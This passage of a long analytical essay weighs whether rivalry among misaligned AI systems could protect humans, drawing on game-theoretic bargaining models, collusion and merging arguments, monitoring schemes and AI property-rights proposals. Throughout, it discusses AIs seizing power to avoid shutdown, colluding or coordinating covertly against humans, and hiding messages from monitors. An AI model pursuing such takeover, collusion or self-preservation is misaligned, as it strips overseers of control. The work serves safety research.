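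Limiting the resources available to every AI system can make an existing lag less dangerous. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the follower starts 51 days after the leader. The follower's defence would be ready after 101 days, one day too late, so the leader wins. If scarcer resources lengthen both attack and defence by half, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. The lag is still 51 days, so the follower finishes its defence after 126 days and survives.

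The example works only if scarcity doesn't change the lag. If a shortage of hardware also delayed the second system's training by half, the lag would grow to 76.5 days and the leader would win again, by 150 days to 151.5. The method also doesn't help when defence takes longer than attack, because slowing both then widens the difference.

A government could instead set a limit on the leader's advantage. Davidson and Hadshar, whose essay examines whether western countries should merge their AI projects into one, list three rules that could stop a leading project from gaining overwhelming power:

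- Outsiders supervise how the project trains and uses its AI.
- The project has to offer cheap access to models close to its best.
- The project has to sell other developers the parameters of any model trained with ten times less effective compute than its best one. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with improvements in algorithms.

The last rule comes closest to setting the size of the capability gap between systems. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the best model on sale would be about a year behind the leader's. If it grew a hundredfold a year, the delay would be six months. Unlike a fixed delay, this one shortens as progress speeds up. But an attack could take only weeks, so a rule meant to keep AI systems in balance would need a factor much smaller than ten. The rule would also give B a model that A's developer had built and knew thoroughly, including its weaknesses.

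Enforcement would need a regulator with power over the leader. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. None of the three is law. A regulator with this power could hold back a leader while others caught up, but the bills would use it to stop models that are dangerous in themselves, and a model could pass every safety test and still put its developer too far ahead.

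An approval requirement that applies only to releases also misses models that a developer keeps for its own use, which may be the strongest. A US regulator has no authority over Chinese developers, so holding back an American leader could let one of them overtake it. Most importantly, once A can improve itself on hardware that it controls, its developer can no longer delay A's progress.

### Whether more rivals are safer

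In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, adding rivals makes attack less attractive. To win outright, a system has to defeat every rival in time, and dividing its effort among them slows each attack. It also faces more enemies while its own defence is unfinished, and more of them could penalise it if an attack fails. More developers should also leave smaller gaps between neighbouring systems.

But every new rival is also a possible attacker. If each AI system independently has a 5 percent chance of preferring confrontation, the chance that at least one of 20 does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. A larger population of systems is also more likely to include an aligned one. Which effect matters more depends on whether one aligned system can protect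 people better than one hostile system can harm them.

A simple calculation combines both effects. Suppose each system has a 5 percent chance of attacking, only the first attacker gets a try, and it has a 90 percent chance of defeating any one rival. If the rivals have separate weaknesses, the attacker has to defeat each one independently, but if they share a weakness, an attack that defeats one defeats them all.

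| Systems | At least one attacks | Outright winner, separate weaknesses | Outright winner, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 36% |
| 20 | 64% | 9% | 58% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.5% | 83% |

If the systems have different weaknesses, going from two systems to about eight nearly doubles the chance that one wins, and it takes about twenty to bring that chance back to its original level. Each additional system makes a winner more likely if they all share a weakness. Variety therefore matters at least as much as numbers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also recommend variety, because an attacker needs longer to plan against rivals with different flaws. Varied systems may have more to gain from trading with one another, too.

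Twenty copies of one model under different brand names would count as a single target. They would probably share motives too, in which case either all twenty would prefer confrontation or none would.

The table also leaves out a slower route to victory, in which an attacker defeats one weak rival, takes its hardware and then moves on to a stronger one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention possible partial victories but don't model them. Even when having many rivals prevents any of them from winning, it weakens the human role.

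One hostile system may be enough to cause a conflict even if it can't win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyzes a single AI that can cooperate with humans or seize power. If the AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step at 99 percent of the one before, and faces a 1 percent chance per step that humans will shut it down, cooperating is worth about 50 units. Seizing power is worth 99 units minus the losses from the takeover, so the AI gains from seizing power if those losses are below about 49 units. Saklakov argues that if the AI would do at least as well by seizing power as by cooperating, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understand this will try to shut it down first.

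Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that when there are several AIs, every equilibrium involves some conflict if even one of them would lose nothing by seizing power. The first AI to move would force the others to react, and it might attack humans mainly to get ahead of another AI. Saklakov mentions that humans could try to play AIs against each other but considers the interactions difficult to formalize.

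The main weakness in applying this to a standoff is that Saklakov assumes a takeover always succeeds, while the purpose of rivals is to make it fail. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends the AI and that any attempt lowers the AI's utility by one unit. With the numbers above, an attempt is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 52 percent chance of success. Rivals that pushed the chance below this would remove the AI's reason to attack.

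Rivals also make waiting more dangerous. If they raised the AI's risk of destruction from 1 to 5 percent per step, and victory would end that risk, cooperation would be worth only about 17 units. The AI would then attack even if its chance of success were only 18 percent. Adding rivals keeps the peace only if the drop in an attacker's chance of success outweighs the rise in its risk of being attacked.

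### One project or several

The number of AI systems depends partly on how many projects build them. A single project could train several different systems, but one management would control them all, and Brin doubts that such systems can be real rivals. Several projects are more likely to produce independent systems.

Davidson and Hadshar think that merging western AI projects would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose misconduct, such as secretly training an AI to favour its developers. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Rules could limit its power, but it might ignore them once it was strong enough. Competitors would be a more reliable check because the project couldn't simply decide to do without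 them.

Davidson and Hadshar are very unsure of their conclusion. They note that governments may fail to control racing among several projects, or may be able to protect only one from theft. Theft also affects the contest between AI systems, because a thief who copies the leader's parameters immediately shortens the lag but creates a rival with exactly the same flaws. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people do, and say that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. They expect the difference between well and badly governed projects to matter more than the number of projects.

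Closely matched developers also have less time for safety. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the larger a country's lead, the less it needs to race and the longer it can pause at the most dangerous stage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as being willing to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains an earlier game by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which any number of companies can each cut safety to improve their chance of winning. Each cut encourages the others to cut more. Trailing developers may cut safety the most, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests.

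Staggered capability has a serious problem. A large lead gives the leading developer time to make its system safe before AI systems escape human control, but lets that system defeat the others once they escape. Humans would have to choose the size of the capability gaps between systems before knowing which danger they would face, and keeping the gaps small as insurance against misaligned AI could make misalignment more likely.

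More developers may also make it harder to stop the race altogether. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence or support a moratorium. It suggests that a moratorium would be rational in fewer situations if more countries were involved, and in more situations if there were greater uncertainty about who is ahead. This matches Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's conclusion about uncertainty but is the opposite of their conclusion about the number of rivals. The difference is mostly about timing, since extra rivals might restrain AI systems that already exist but also make it more likely that someone builds them in the first place.

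Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede much of this. With more projects, humanity would be less likely to decide never to build power-seeking AI, and such systems would be harder to find and disable early, so adding projects may not make people safer overall. Having more kinds of systems also makes alignment harder, because a method that aligns one kind may not work on another. They are more confident about measures that don't require more systems or more kinds of them, such as ensuring that a system loses a lot if its attack fails and keeping systems unsure which of them is ahead.

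### Making technology spread

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offers a way to limit leads without setting the number of competitors. His essay *Balance of power* (2025) is about governments, companies and mass movements, and doesn't consider AI systems that compete on their own behalf. Buterin argues that large organizations tend to pull further ahead because size makes them more efficient. The spread of knowledge used to limit this, but a company can now sell a product worldwide while keeping control of how it works.

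He therefore wants governments to make technology spread. He points to the European Union's requirement that devices use a common charging port, China's rules requiring foreign companies to share technology, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests taxing products more heavily when their makers keep the technology to themselves.

Similar rules for AI developers would shorten the lag by letting followers use the leader's discoveries. Unlike planned steps, Buterin's approach wouldn't require a regulator to measure every system and decide how far apart they should be. Sharing knowledge also leaves more room for variety than sharing finished models, because developers can apply the same discovery in different ways. But sharing knowledge would put dangerous abilities in more hands, which Davidson and Hadshar count among the main risks of having several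 projects.

Someone also has to enforce the sharing. In Buterin's examples this is usually a government, which is one of the powers he wants to limit. A government can tax a company or rewrite its employment contracts, but it would have much less control over A, which could keep a discovery secret by not writing it down anywhere people can read.

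## Whether rivals would settle with each other at human expense

A and B both lose something whenever they fight, so both have a reason to look for a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fail to find one, since they could agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce and keep what they would lose by fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting destroys value worth 10 to each side. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both prefer any split between 40-60 and 60-40. More generally, if A's chance of winning is *p*, both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between 100*p* − 10 and 100*p* + 10. With a 70 percent chance of winning, A would therefore get between 60 and 80 in a settlement. The width of this range equals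 the total value that fighting would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

This result assumes that neither side likes gambling with everything it has, and that the two sides can divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks few disputes fail the second condition, because rivals can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Energy and computing hardware are easier to divide than many things that states have fought over, such as a throne.

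Human support would still be worth something during the negotiations, because each side's share depends on how it would do in a war. If humans could raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, their promise of help would be worth about 10 to A. But if A and B each give humans 5 to stay neutral, the odds are still even and each side has 5 less than before. Both would therefore gain from a pact to offer humans nothing. Such a pact is the kind of coalition among sellers that, in Simmel's account, reverses the buyers' advantage.

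### Why rational rivals sometimes fight

Private information is one obstacle to a deal. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If each believes it has more than a 60 percent chance of winning, each wants more than half of what is at stake, and no split satisfies both.

Rivals that disagree about their relative strength may not be able to resolve the disagreement by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders judged the two armies much more accurately than Russia's leaders did. Fearon explains that the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, and that revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in its rival's software would face the same difficulty, because describing the flaw would prove that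 the threat was real but also let the rival fix it.

The other main obstacle is that neither side can commit to keeping a deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

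A large advantage from attacking first has this effect in the example above. Suppose each side has a 65 percent chance of winning if it strikes first. Each then needs at least 65 − 10 = 55 to keep the peace, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon doubts that such a situation has often caused wars between states, even in 1914, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle. But it may matter more for A and B if a single cyberattack could disable most of a rival's hardware.

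A change in relative strength can also prevent a deal. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide every year for ten years. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything still to be divided. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but next year A's chance will rise to 90 percent. B can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490 from fighting now. From next year, A will only need to leave B what B could then expect from a war, which is 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80. Even if A gave B everything this year, B would get only 180, so B attacks now. Both would do better with an equal split every year, which would give them 500 each, but B has no way to hold A to it. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that seem different.

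Shifts in power probably harm deals between AIs and humans more than deals between two AIs. Goldstein expects AI abilities to keep growing, sometimes in jumps, so humans would be bargaining with strength they were about to lose. But A and B could both grow quickly and still be evenly matched. Goldstein also thinks that AIs and humans would lack focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a border or a ban on attacking cities. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so a rule protecting cities and civilians would restrain only the AIs. A and B could more easily agree to leave each other's data centres alone.

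### Reasons to expect a deal between AIs

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AIs might overcome the commitment problem by merging. Suppose two AIs each have a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how much the AI wants it. They could build a successor whose utility function was a weighted average of theirs and hand over all their resources to it, which would leave nobody able to break the agreement.

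Dai illustrates the weakness of ordinary agreements with a war that one side has a 90 percent chance of winning and that would cost each side $1 trillion. The two sides could save that money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if the stronger side lost the roll, it could still go to war. The weaker side would therefore lose 99 percent of the time instead of 90, so it has no reason to agree to the roll. A joint successor would avoid this problem because the stronger side would have nothing left to attack with.

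The rivals would have to choose the weights carefully. Suppose a unit of energy can produce either three units of what A wants or one unit of what B wants. A successor that gave both goals equal weight would spend all the energy on A's goal. B would presumably foresee this and insist on a fixed share of the energy, or on a much higher weight for its goal.

A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals. Dai also points out that such an AI probably couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, because the two would have incompatible goals for their successor. If merging were a large advantage, the AIs that remain under human control would miss out on it.

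In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the hope for useful rivalry among AIs to a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The sociopaths begin in hostile factions, which helps the children, and the children may even have a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the children to stay in power only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Brin's proposed rewards for AIs that expose each other, such as memory and processing power, would be treasure of this kind.

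They expect the pressure to be greatest if humans use the AIs to work out how to align a superintelligence, because success would permanently end the AIs' chance of taking the world's resources. In the comparison, the children ask the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever.

The comparison depends on the sociopaths being able to take the treasure. If the children were the only ones who knew how to run the waterworks, the sociopaths would have no water after they revolted. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore stronger where humans merely own the chips than where human work keeps the chip factories running.

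Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, describes another way AIs might agree. Good reasoning about a given problem tends toward the same answer, so very capable AIs may come to think alike even if they want different things. Each could then predict what the others would do by examining its own reasoning. If each concluded that it would join a plot exactly when the others would, they could act together without exchanging messages. Some writers call this acausal coordination. Humans couldn't take part because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough, and the AIs couldn't count on humans to reason the way the AIs do.

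Ruthenis finds it plausible that rival AIs would settle with each other at human expense, and doesn't think this would require a plot. Powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more precisely than they can talk to a weaker one. If humans offer to help A against B but take an hour to reply to each message, A and B can go through 3,600 rounds of negotiation in that hour by exchanging a proposal every second. A can use the human offer to extract a concession from B, B can respond with something better, and by the time humans reply, A may no longer need their help. Ruthenis compares this to colonial powers that hated each other but still combined against local peoples. Critics reply that colonial powers mostly competed and that local allies sometimes did fairly well.

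But speed alone doesn't solve the commitment problem. A and B could discuss terms 3,600 times and each still expect the other to cheat. Ruthenis's argument is more convincing about who would shape a deal than about whether the deal would hold.

### Doubts about merging and mutual trust

Present AI systems are neural networks without a utility function that anyone could copy out and average with another's. Whatever goals they have are probably spread through billions of parameters. Critics of Dai's argument say that two such systems reading each other's code would be like two people comparing brain scans. Dai answers that AIs wouldn't need explicit utility functions, because they could negotiate a compromise and train a successor to follow it. He also expects developers and competition to favour AIs that coordinate well, so today's systems may be a poor guide to future ones.

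In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi points out that when two sides build a successor together, one could hide a weakness in it, and the less skilled side might fail to find it. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he also doubts that merging models by averaging their parameters has much practical use. He sees a clearer use for simulation, because anyone choosing a business partner would like to run that partner through a thousand situations and see whether it ever committed fraud.

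An AI could let a rival test a copy of it to see whether it would keep a deal, but the rival would have to know that the copy was genuine. The AI might hand over a more honest version, or the copy might recognize the test and behave well until it ended. AIs may also escape punishment more easily than people, because a program that breaks an agreement can move to another computer under another name.

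Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better. Clifton accepts that such systems may be much better than people at proving what they intend, but gives reasons they might still fight. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a trustworthy successor. Making themselves easier to inspect could take so long that they fall behind a rival. And some facts about a very complex system may be impossible to prove without simulating all of it.

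Better ways to share information could remove part of the difficulty. A could reveal its strength only if B first made a binding promise not to exploit what it learned. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study computer agents that can make such conditional promises. When the agents can disclose information conditionally and commit themselves, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone) in which they avoid wasteful conflict. The result doesn't guarantee that the agents will find it.

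Rival AI systems may fail to settle because each commits itself too early to demanding too much. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A will give in if B commits itself to demanding 70 out of 100. If A refuses, they fight, and B gets 40. B expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64, which is better than the 50 from an equal split. If A reasons in the same way, both make the commitment and end up with 40 each. Keeping commitments more reliably makes this worse, because neither can back down.

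DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* allows for more flexible commitments. One AI might follow a rule such as demanding everything if it can prove the other will accept, and otherwise taking no less than half. The AIs can also make partial commitments first, learn more about each other, or close a communication channel so the other has nothing to gain from an early threat. DiGiovanni doesn't assume they will reach an equilibrium, and the possible results include a peaceful split and a fight over incompatible demands.

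Doubts about merging therefore give humans only limited comfort. If A and B can't trust each other, they are less likely to combine against humans but more likely to go to war, and humans would suffer much of the damage.

### Whether some AIs would side with humans

Critics of Ruthenis argue that misaligned AIs have no more in common with each other than with humans, since each wants the same energy and hardware for a different purpose. Over the long run, one AI's gain is another's loss, so any alliance between them is temporary, and one AI might just as well ally with humans against another.

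Yudkowsky's side of this dispute depends on the difference between wanting different things and wanting exactly opposite things. Suppose two AIs, A and B, want exactly opposite things, so that A scores 1 if it gets everything, −1 if B does, and 0 if both are destroyed. A coin toss for everything is then worth 0 to A, the same as mutual destruction. But if A cares only about its own goal, it scores 0 whether B wins or both are destroyed, so the coin toss is worth 0.5. Two AIs with unrelated goals can therefore both gain from removing humans and then tossing a coin, even though only one can win the toss.

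This calculation shows that the AIs could gain from an alliance, but not that they would choose each other over humans, since, as the critics point out, A and humans could gain from an alliance too. The critics are less convincing when they take comfort from the alliance between A and B being temporary, because it would need to last only long enough to remove humans.

The critics have a better argument if some of the AIs are partly aligned. These AIs would have a common cause, because they would all want at least some of what humans want. Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and three of them want a future in which people flourish. If those three win, the same future largely satisfies all of them, whereas if the other seven win and divide everything equally, each gets only about 14 percent. The partly aligned AIs would have more to gain from winning and less to dispute afterwards.

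The three AIs loyal to humans could still lose, because they and a weak humanity would face seven equally strong AIs, unless some of those seven preferred a small share guaranteed by the human side to a gamble. Dai's point about corrigible AIs also applies here, since loyalty to humans might keep the three from using the strongest kinds of commitment.

### Making collusion difficult

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks researchers have neglected useful safety methods because they assume that advanced AIs will inevitably collude. He argues that people can build arrangements in which collusion is very difficult, though he doesn't claim that every group of AIs would fail to collude. He also argues that these arrangements are practical ways to get reliable answers.

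In Drexler's proposal, several AI systems suggest answers to a question, and other systems look for errors or deception in them. The systems have different training and different tasks, some of them directly opposed. They can communicate only through a few channels. Each handles a problem without remembering earlier ones, so it can't build trust or punish another system for past behaviour. It may also know little about who else is involved or whether it is being tested.

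The number of critics matters if a report from any one of them is enough to stop a plot. If each critic independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the plot has an 11 percent chance of escaping ten critics and about a 1 percent chance of escaping twenty. The critics have to differ from one another, though, because twenty copies of one critic would probably all make the same choice.

A warning from one AI about others is useful only if humans can act on it. In Drexler's arrangement, they can presumably switch off a system or discard its answer. But if fifteen out of twenty independent AIs with their own hardware were strong enough to defeat humans and the remaining five, a warning from one of the five would change little. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to gather enough supporters, and humans facing twenty such AIs might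 have the same problem.

Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asks what humans would do with them before someone builds much stronger ones. Drexler would use them for engineering and planning, so that strong defences exist before a hostile system appears. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a monitor has to be clever enough to understand every trick of the systems it watches, but not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself. They also point out that models can already send each other hidden messages.

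Drexler makes a good case that collusion is avoidable among systems that humans design and control. He offers much less reassurance about A and B, which choose their own partners, remember past dealings and communicate as they like.

### Why AIs might respect human property

Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, proposes giving AIs the right to earn wages, own things and make contracts. He thinks they would then have a selfish reason to leave humans alone, because an AI that helped take everything humans own could be the next victim.

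Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would feel less safe, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing. He cites War Communism, the Soviet Russian policy under which the state seized industry and requisitioned food. In the interview, he says industrial output fell by about 80 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy was probably not the only cause.

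Assadi argues that AIs' fear of other AIs could protect humans from robbery, even if AIs didn't need human workers or support and humans lived entirely on rent and dividends. There might be several generations of AI, with the oldest slightly more useful than humans. If the newer AIs rob humans for being useless, the oldest AIs can expect the same treatment once they become obsolete. They might stop working in protest, so even an AI that felt completely safe could lose more from the robbery than it gained.

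Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that AIs could respect each other's property while taking everything from humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. All the AIs would prefer that rule to one under which humans owned most of the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws put mice in charge of the human residents. We can doubt that the mice would keep control without knowing when they would lose it.

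The dispute is largely about where AIs would draw the line between owners and everyone else. Assadi admits that AIs could adopt a rule that protects only AIs, or only those with superhuman skill at coordination. He considers both less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside people in the same organizations. An AI might then have more in common with its human colleagues than with an unfamiliar AI elsewhere.

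Filan notes in the interview that fear of being treated the same way by something stronger doesn't stop people from killing pigs. Assadi replies that animals can't understand a trade or respect property in return, whereas humans can do both. A person selling ice cream on a beach may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon still doesn't seize the ice cream. This example is weaker than it looks because the seller and Amazon are both subject to a government that neither controls.

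Filan also worries that even if each AI has only a small chance of robbing humans, perhaps 0.5 percent, one robbery would give the others less reason to hold back. Assadi concedes the danger but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures depend heavily on his view that one AI is unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest.

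If Assadi is right, peace among AIs is good for humans as long as its rules cover humans too. That safety depends on AIs trusting a common set of rules, whereas safety in the standoff depends on AIs needing human help because they don't trust each other.

### When joining against humans pays

In a simple example, two AI systems, A and B, compete for resources worth 100, and each controls half. Each pays humans 10 for their support and spends 5 on guarding against the other, which leaves it with 35. If A and B worked together to remove humans and then stopped guarding against each other, each would have 50. If they tried and failed, each would have nothing.

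Joining is worth 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so it is better than the present 35 only if the chance of success is above 70 percent. But A and B may trust each other less after such a betrayal. They might guard their hardware more heavily, or weaker AIs might refuse to work for them, as Assadi expects.

| Share of the 50 lost to distrust | What each AI gets if they succeed | Joining pays above |
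|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 70% |
| 10% | 45 | 78% |
| 20% | 40 | 88% |
| 30% | 35 | Never |

With a 30 percent loss, even certain success would give each AI only what it already has. Distrust can prevent an alliance against humans without making it impossible, as long as the AIs would gain less from the alliance than from their rivalry.

A more intense rivalry weakens this protection. If each AI had to spend 15 on guarding instead of 5, each would have only 25 under the rivalry. Joining would then be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 50 percent, or above 71 percent with the 30 percent loss. If the AIs made peace with each other but kept paying humans, each would have 40, and joining would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time even without any distrust. So humans who deliberately made A and B more hostile to each other could give them a stronger reason to remove the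 humans who benefited.

Rewarding informers can also discourage plots. Suppose B tells humans about a plot and they transfer 10 from A to B as a reward. B then has 45, so it would rather inform than join unless the plot had more than a 90 percent chance of success. Humans couldn't safely go as far as destroying A, because that would leave B without a rival. B would also have to believe that humans would still be able to give the reward after using its information.

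All of these numbers would change over time. If the chance of success were 60 percent now and rose by five points a year as human strength declined, it would pass 70 percent after two years. An alliance that made no sense when humans set up the standoff could then become attractive, even if the goals of A and B had not changed.

### Promises to each other and promises to humans

Both the chance of success and the loss from distrust depend on how well AIs can commit to a deal. If A and B can build a joint successor that both trust, they can plan the attack without fear of betrayal and stop guarding against each other afterwards. If they can't, each has to worry that the other will report it to humans beforehand or attack it once humans are gone. People who expect a deal at human expense and people who expect lasting rivalry generally disagree about whether AIs will solve this problem.

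AIs that could make binding promises might also make them to humans, which would allow a settlement that included everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this because humans couldn't judge whether a proposed AI design would keep the agreement. Ruthenis argues that if people understood AI goals well enough to check such a promise, they could build an aligned AI directly and wouldn't need to set misaligned ones against each other.

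Humans can check some promises without understanding everything A wants. For example, they can check that A's chips still need a licence that humans can withdraw. A promise backed by something humans physically control is easier to verify than a promise about A's goals, but it protects humans only while they keep that control.

A would also have to trust humans. A government that promised not to shut A down could lose the next election, and its successor might see A as a threat that should be removed. B may be a safer partner if it can prove what it will do. Property rights and enforceable contracts would make human promises somewhat more credible, but only while A expected courts to remain independent and governments to obey them.

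Even an AI that could bind itself to humans might decide not to. In the example, A and B each give up 10 for human support, which they would keep under a deal without humans. They would have a reason to include humans if human work was still hard to replace, if an attack was likely to fail, or if they feared what the same rule would later allow stronger AIs to do to them.

If Clifton is right that early AI systems could start wars before they can make reliable promises, there may be a period in which rivalry between AIs protects humans from a joint attack. A and B would also find it hardest to avoid a war during that period, because neither could make reliable promises.

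## How humans could lose the deciding role while the rivalry continues

Even if AI systems A and B never settle with each other and neither wins, both could stop needing humans. Most horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Farmers still competed with one another, but no longer needed horses to do it. Aydin Mohseni gives this example in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, which models how much humans can get from an AI that depends on them.

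### When AI systems stop needing human work

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI bargain over one unit of resources. The result depends mainly on five quantities:

- Independence (θ) is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without humans.
- The AI's cost of conflict (γ) is the fraction of its full output that it would lose if bargaining failed.
- The human baseline is the share of resources that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, this share is one third.
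- Bargaining power is the AI's advantage in patience, speed and the ability to commit itself.
- Alignment is how much the AI cares about human welfare compared with its own goal.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. If it gives them a share *x*, it keeps 1 − *x* to use at full productivity. Without a deal, it gets θ − γ, so it accepts only if *x* is less than 1 − θ + γ. With a baseline of one third, humans can do well with an AI that is 50 percent independent, because it would concede up to half. An AI that is 80 percent independent would concede at most 20 percent, or 40 percent if humans could also destroy a fifth of its output.

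As an AI becomes more capable and its output grows, human threats matter less to it because the same damage is a smaller share of that output. Damage worth 20 units is a fifth of an output of 100 but only a fiftieth of an output of 1,000. The AI may still need humans as much as before, since its output may grow equally with and without them.

These limits are the most humans could get, and they may get much less. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working, or enough to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. If a 5 percent share keeps them working and they would have almost nothing without a deal, their welfare falls to about 22 percent of its level before AI.

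Rivalry between AI systems helps with this part of the problem. Mohseni finds that if two AIs bid for human cooperation, the human share rises to 1 − θ, the full value of what humans add, where θ is how independent the AIs are of humans. In one of his examples, humans facing a single AI fall below their baseline when the AI is about 34 percent independent. With competing bidders, they could stay above that baseline until the AIs were 67 percent independent. After that, more bidders wouldn't help, because each would hardly need human cooperation.

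Mohseni's bidders value humans only for what humans produce, and an AI that loses the bidding carries on alone. A and B might pay much more, since losing human support could mean losing the contest. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 49, humans have 2, and the contest favors the stronger side enough that human support gives either AI a 69 percent chance of winning. Each AI would then pay up to 38 percent of the prize to have humans on its side rather than its rival's. But if both AIs become ten times as strong while human strength stays the same, the most each would pay falls to about 4 percent.

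The rivalry could even speed up this loss. B could win over the human workers A depends on, so A has a reason to replace them with robots even if the robots cost more.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that human leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable. New kinds of human work might keep appearing, and AI could then continue to depend on humans. An AI that could get everything it wanted without touching human resources might also leave people no worse off. Otherwise, once humans have no leverage, only alignment can keep them above their baseline. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the alignment required approaches perfection as the AI grows more capable.

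### Penalties and early commitments

Competition among AIs can weaken this alignment through the selection that Beren describes. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 20 percent of their resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. The misaligned ones spread unless penalties take more than 20 percent of their resources on average. If monitors catch them half the time and take 30 percent of their resources, the average loss is 15 percent and they spread. Catching them 80 percent of the time and taking half raises the average loss to 40 percent, and they die out.

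The result changes if the monitors come from the same population and misaligned monitors don't report anyone. In the second example, misaligned AIs then take over once they make up more than half of the population. This is a problem for Brin's plan to have AIs watch each other, since A and B are both misaligned from the start. But Brin would reward AIs for reporting, which the model leaves out, and a misaligned AI might report others to get the reward.

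Humans could also use their leverage while they still have it. In another part of the model, they can stop the development of more capable and independent AI after a first agreement. They do so if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could have gained from continuing, just as a rival may attack because it is about to become weaker. Mohseni therefore recommends building devices that bind AI to future terms while humans can still halt the transition, because a device built later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. The device would still have to work against an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it.

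A moderately well-aligned AI doesn't necessarily make this easier. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans wastefully halt development in 65 percent of the cases he tests when the AI has no alignment, and in 86 percent when its alignment is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The better-aligned AI gives humans a more generous first deal, so they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halts disappear only when alignment is almost perfect.

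### Whether trade would keep humans useful

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose contract and property rights for AIs, as Assadi does. A contract in which each side promised not to attack the other would be worthless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine design. Each exchange would give each side a reason to keep the other around for the next one.

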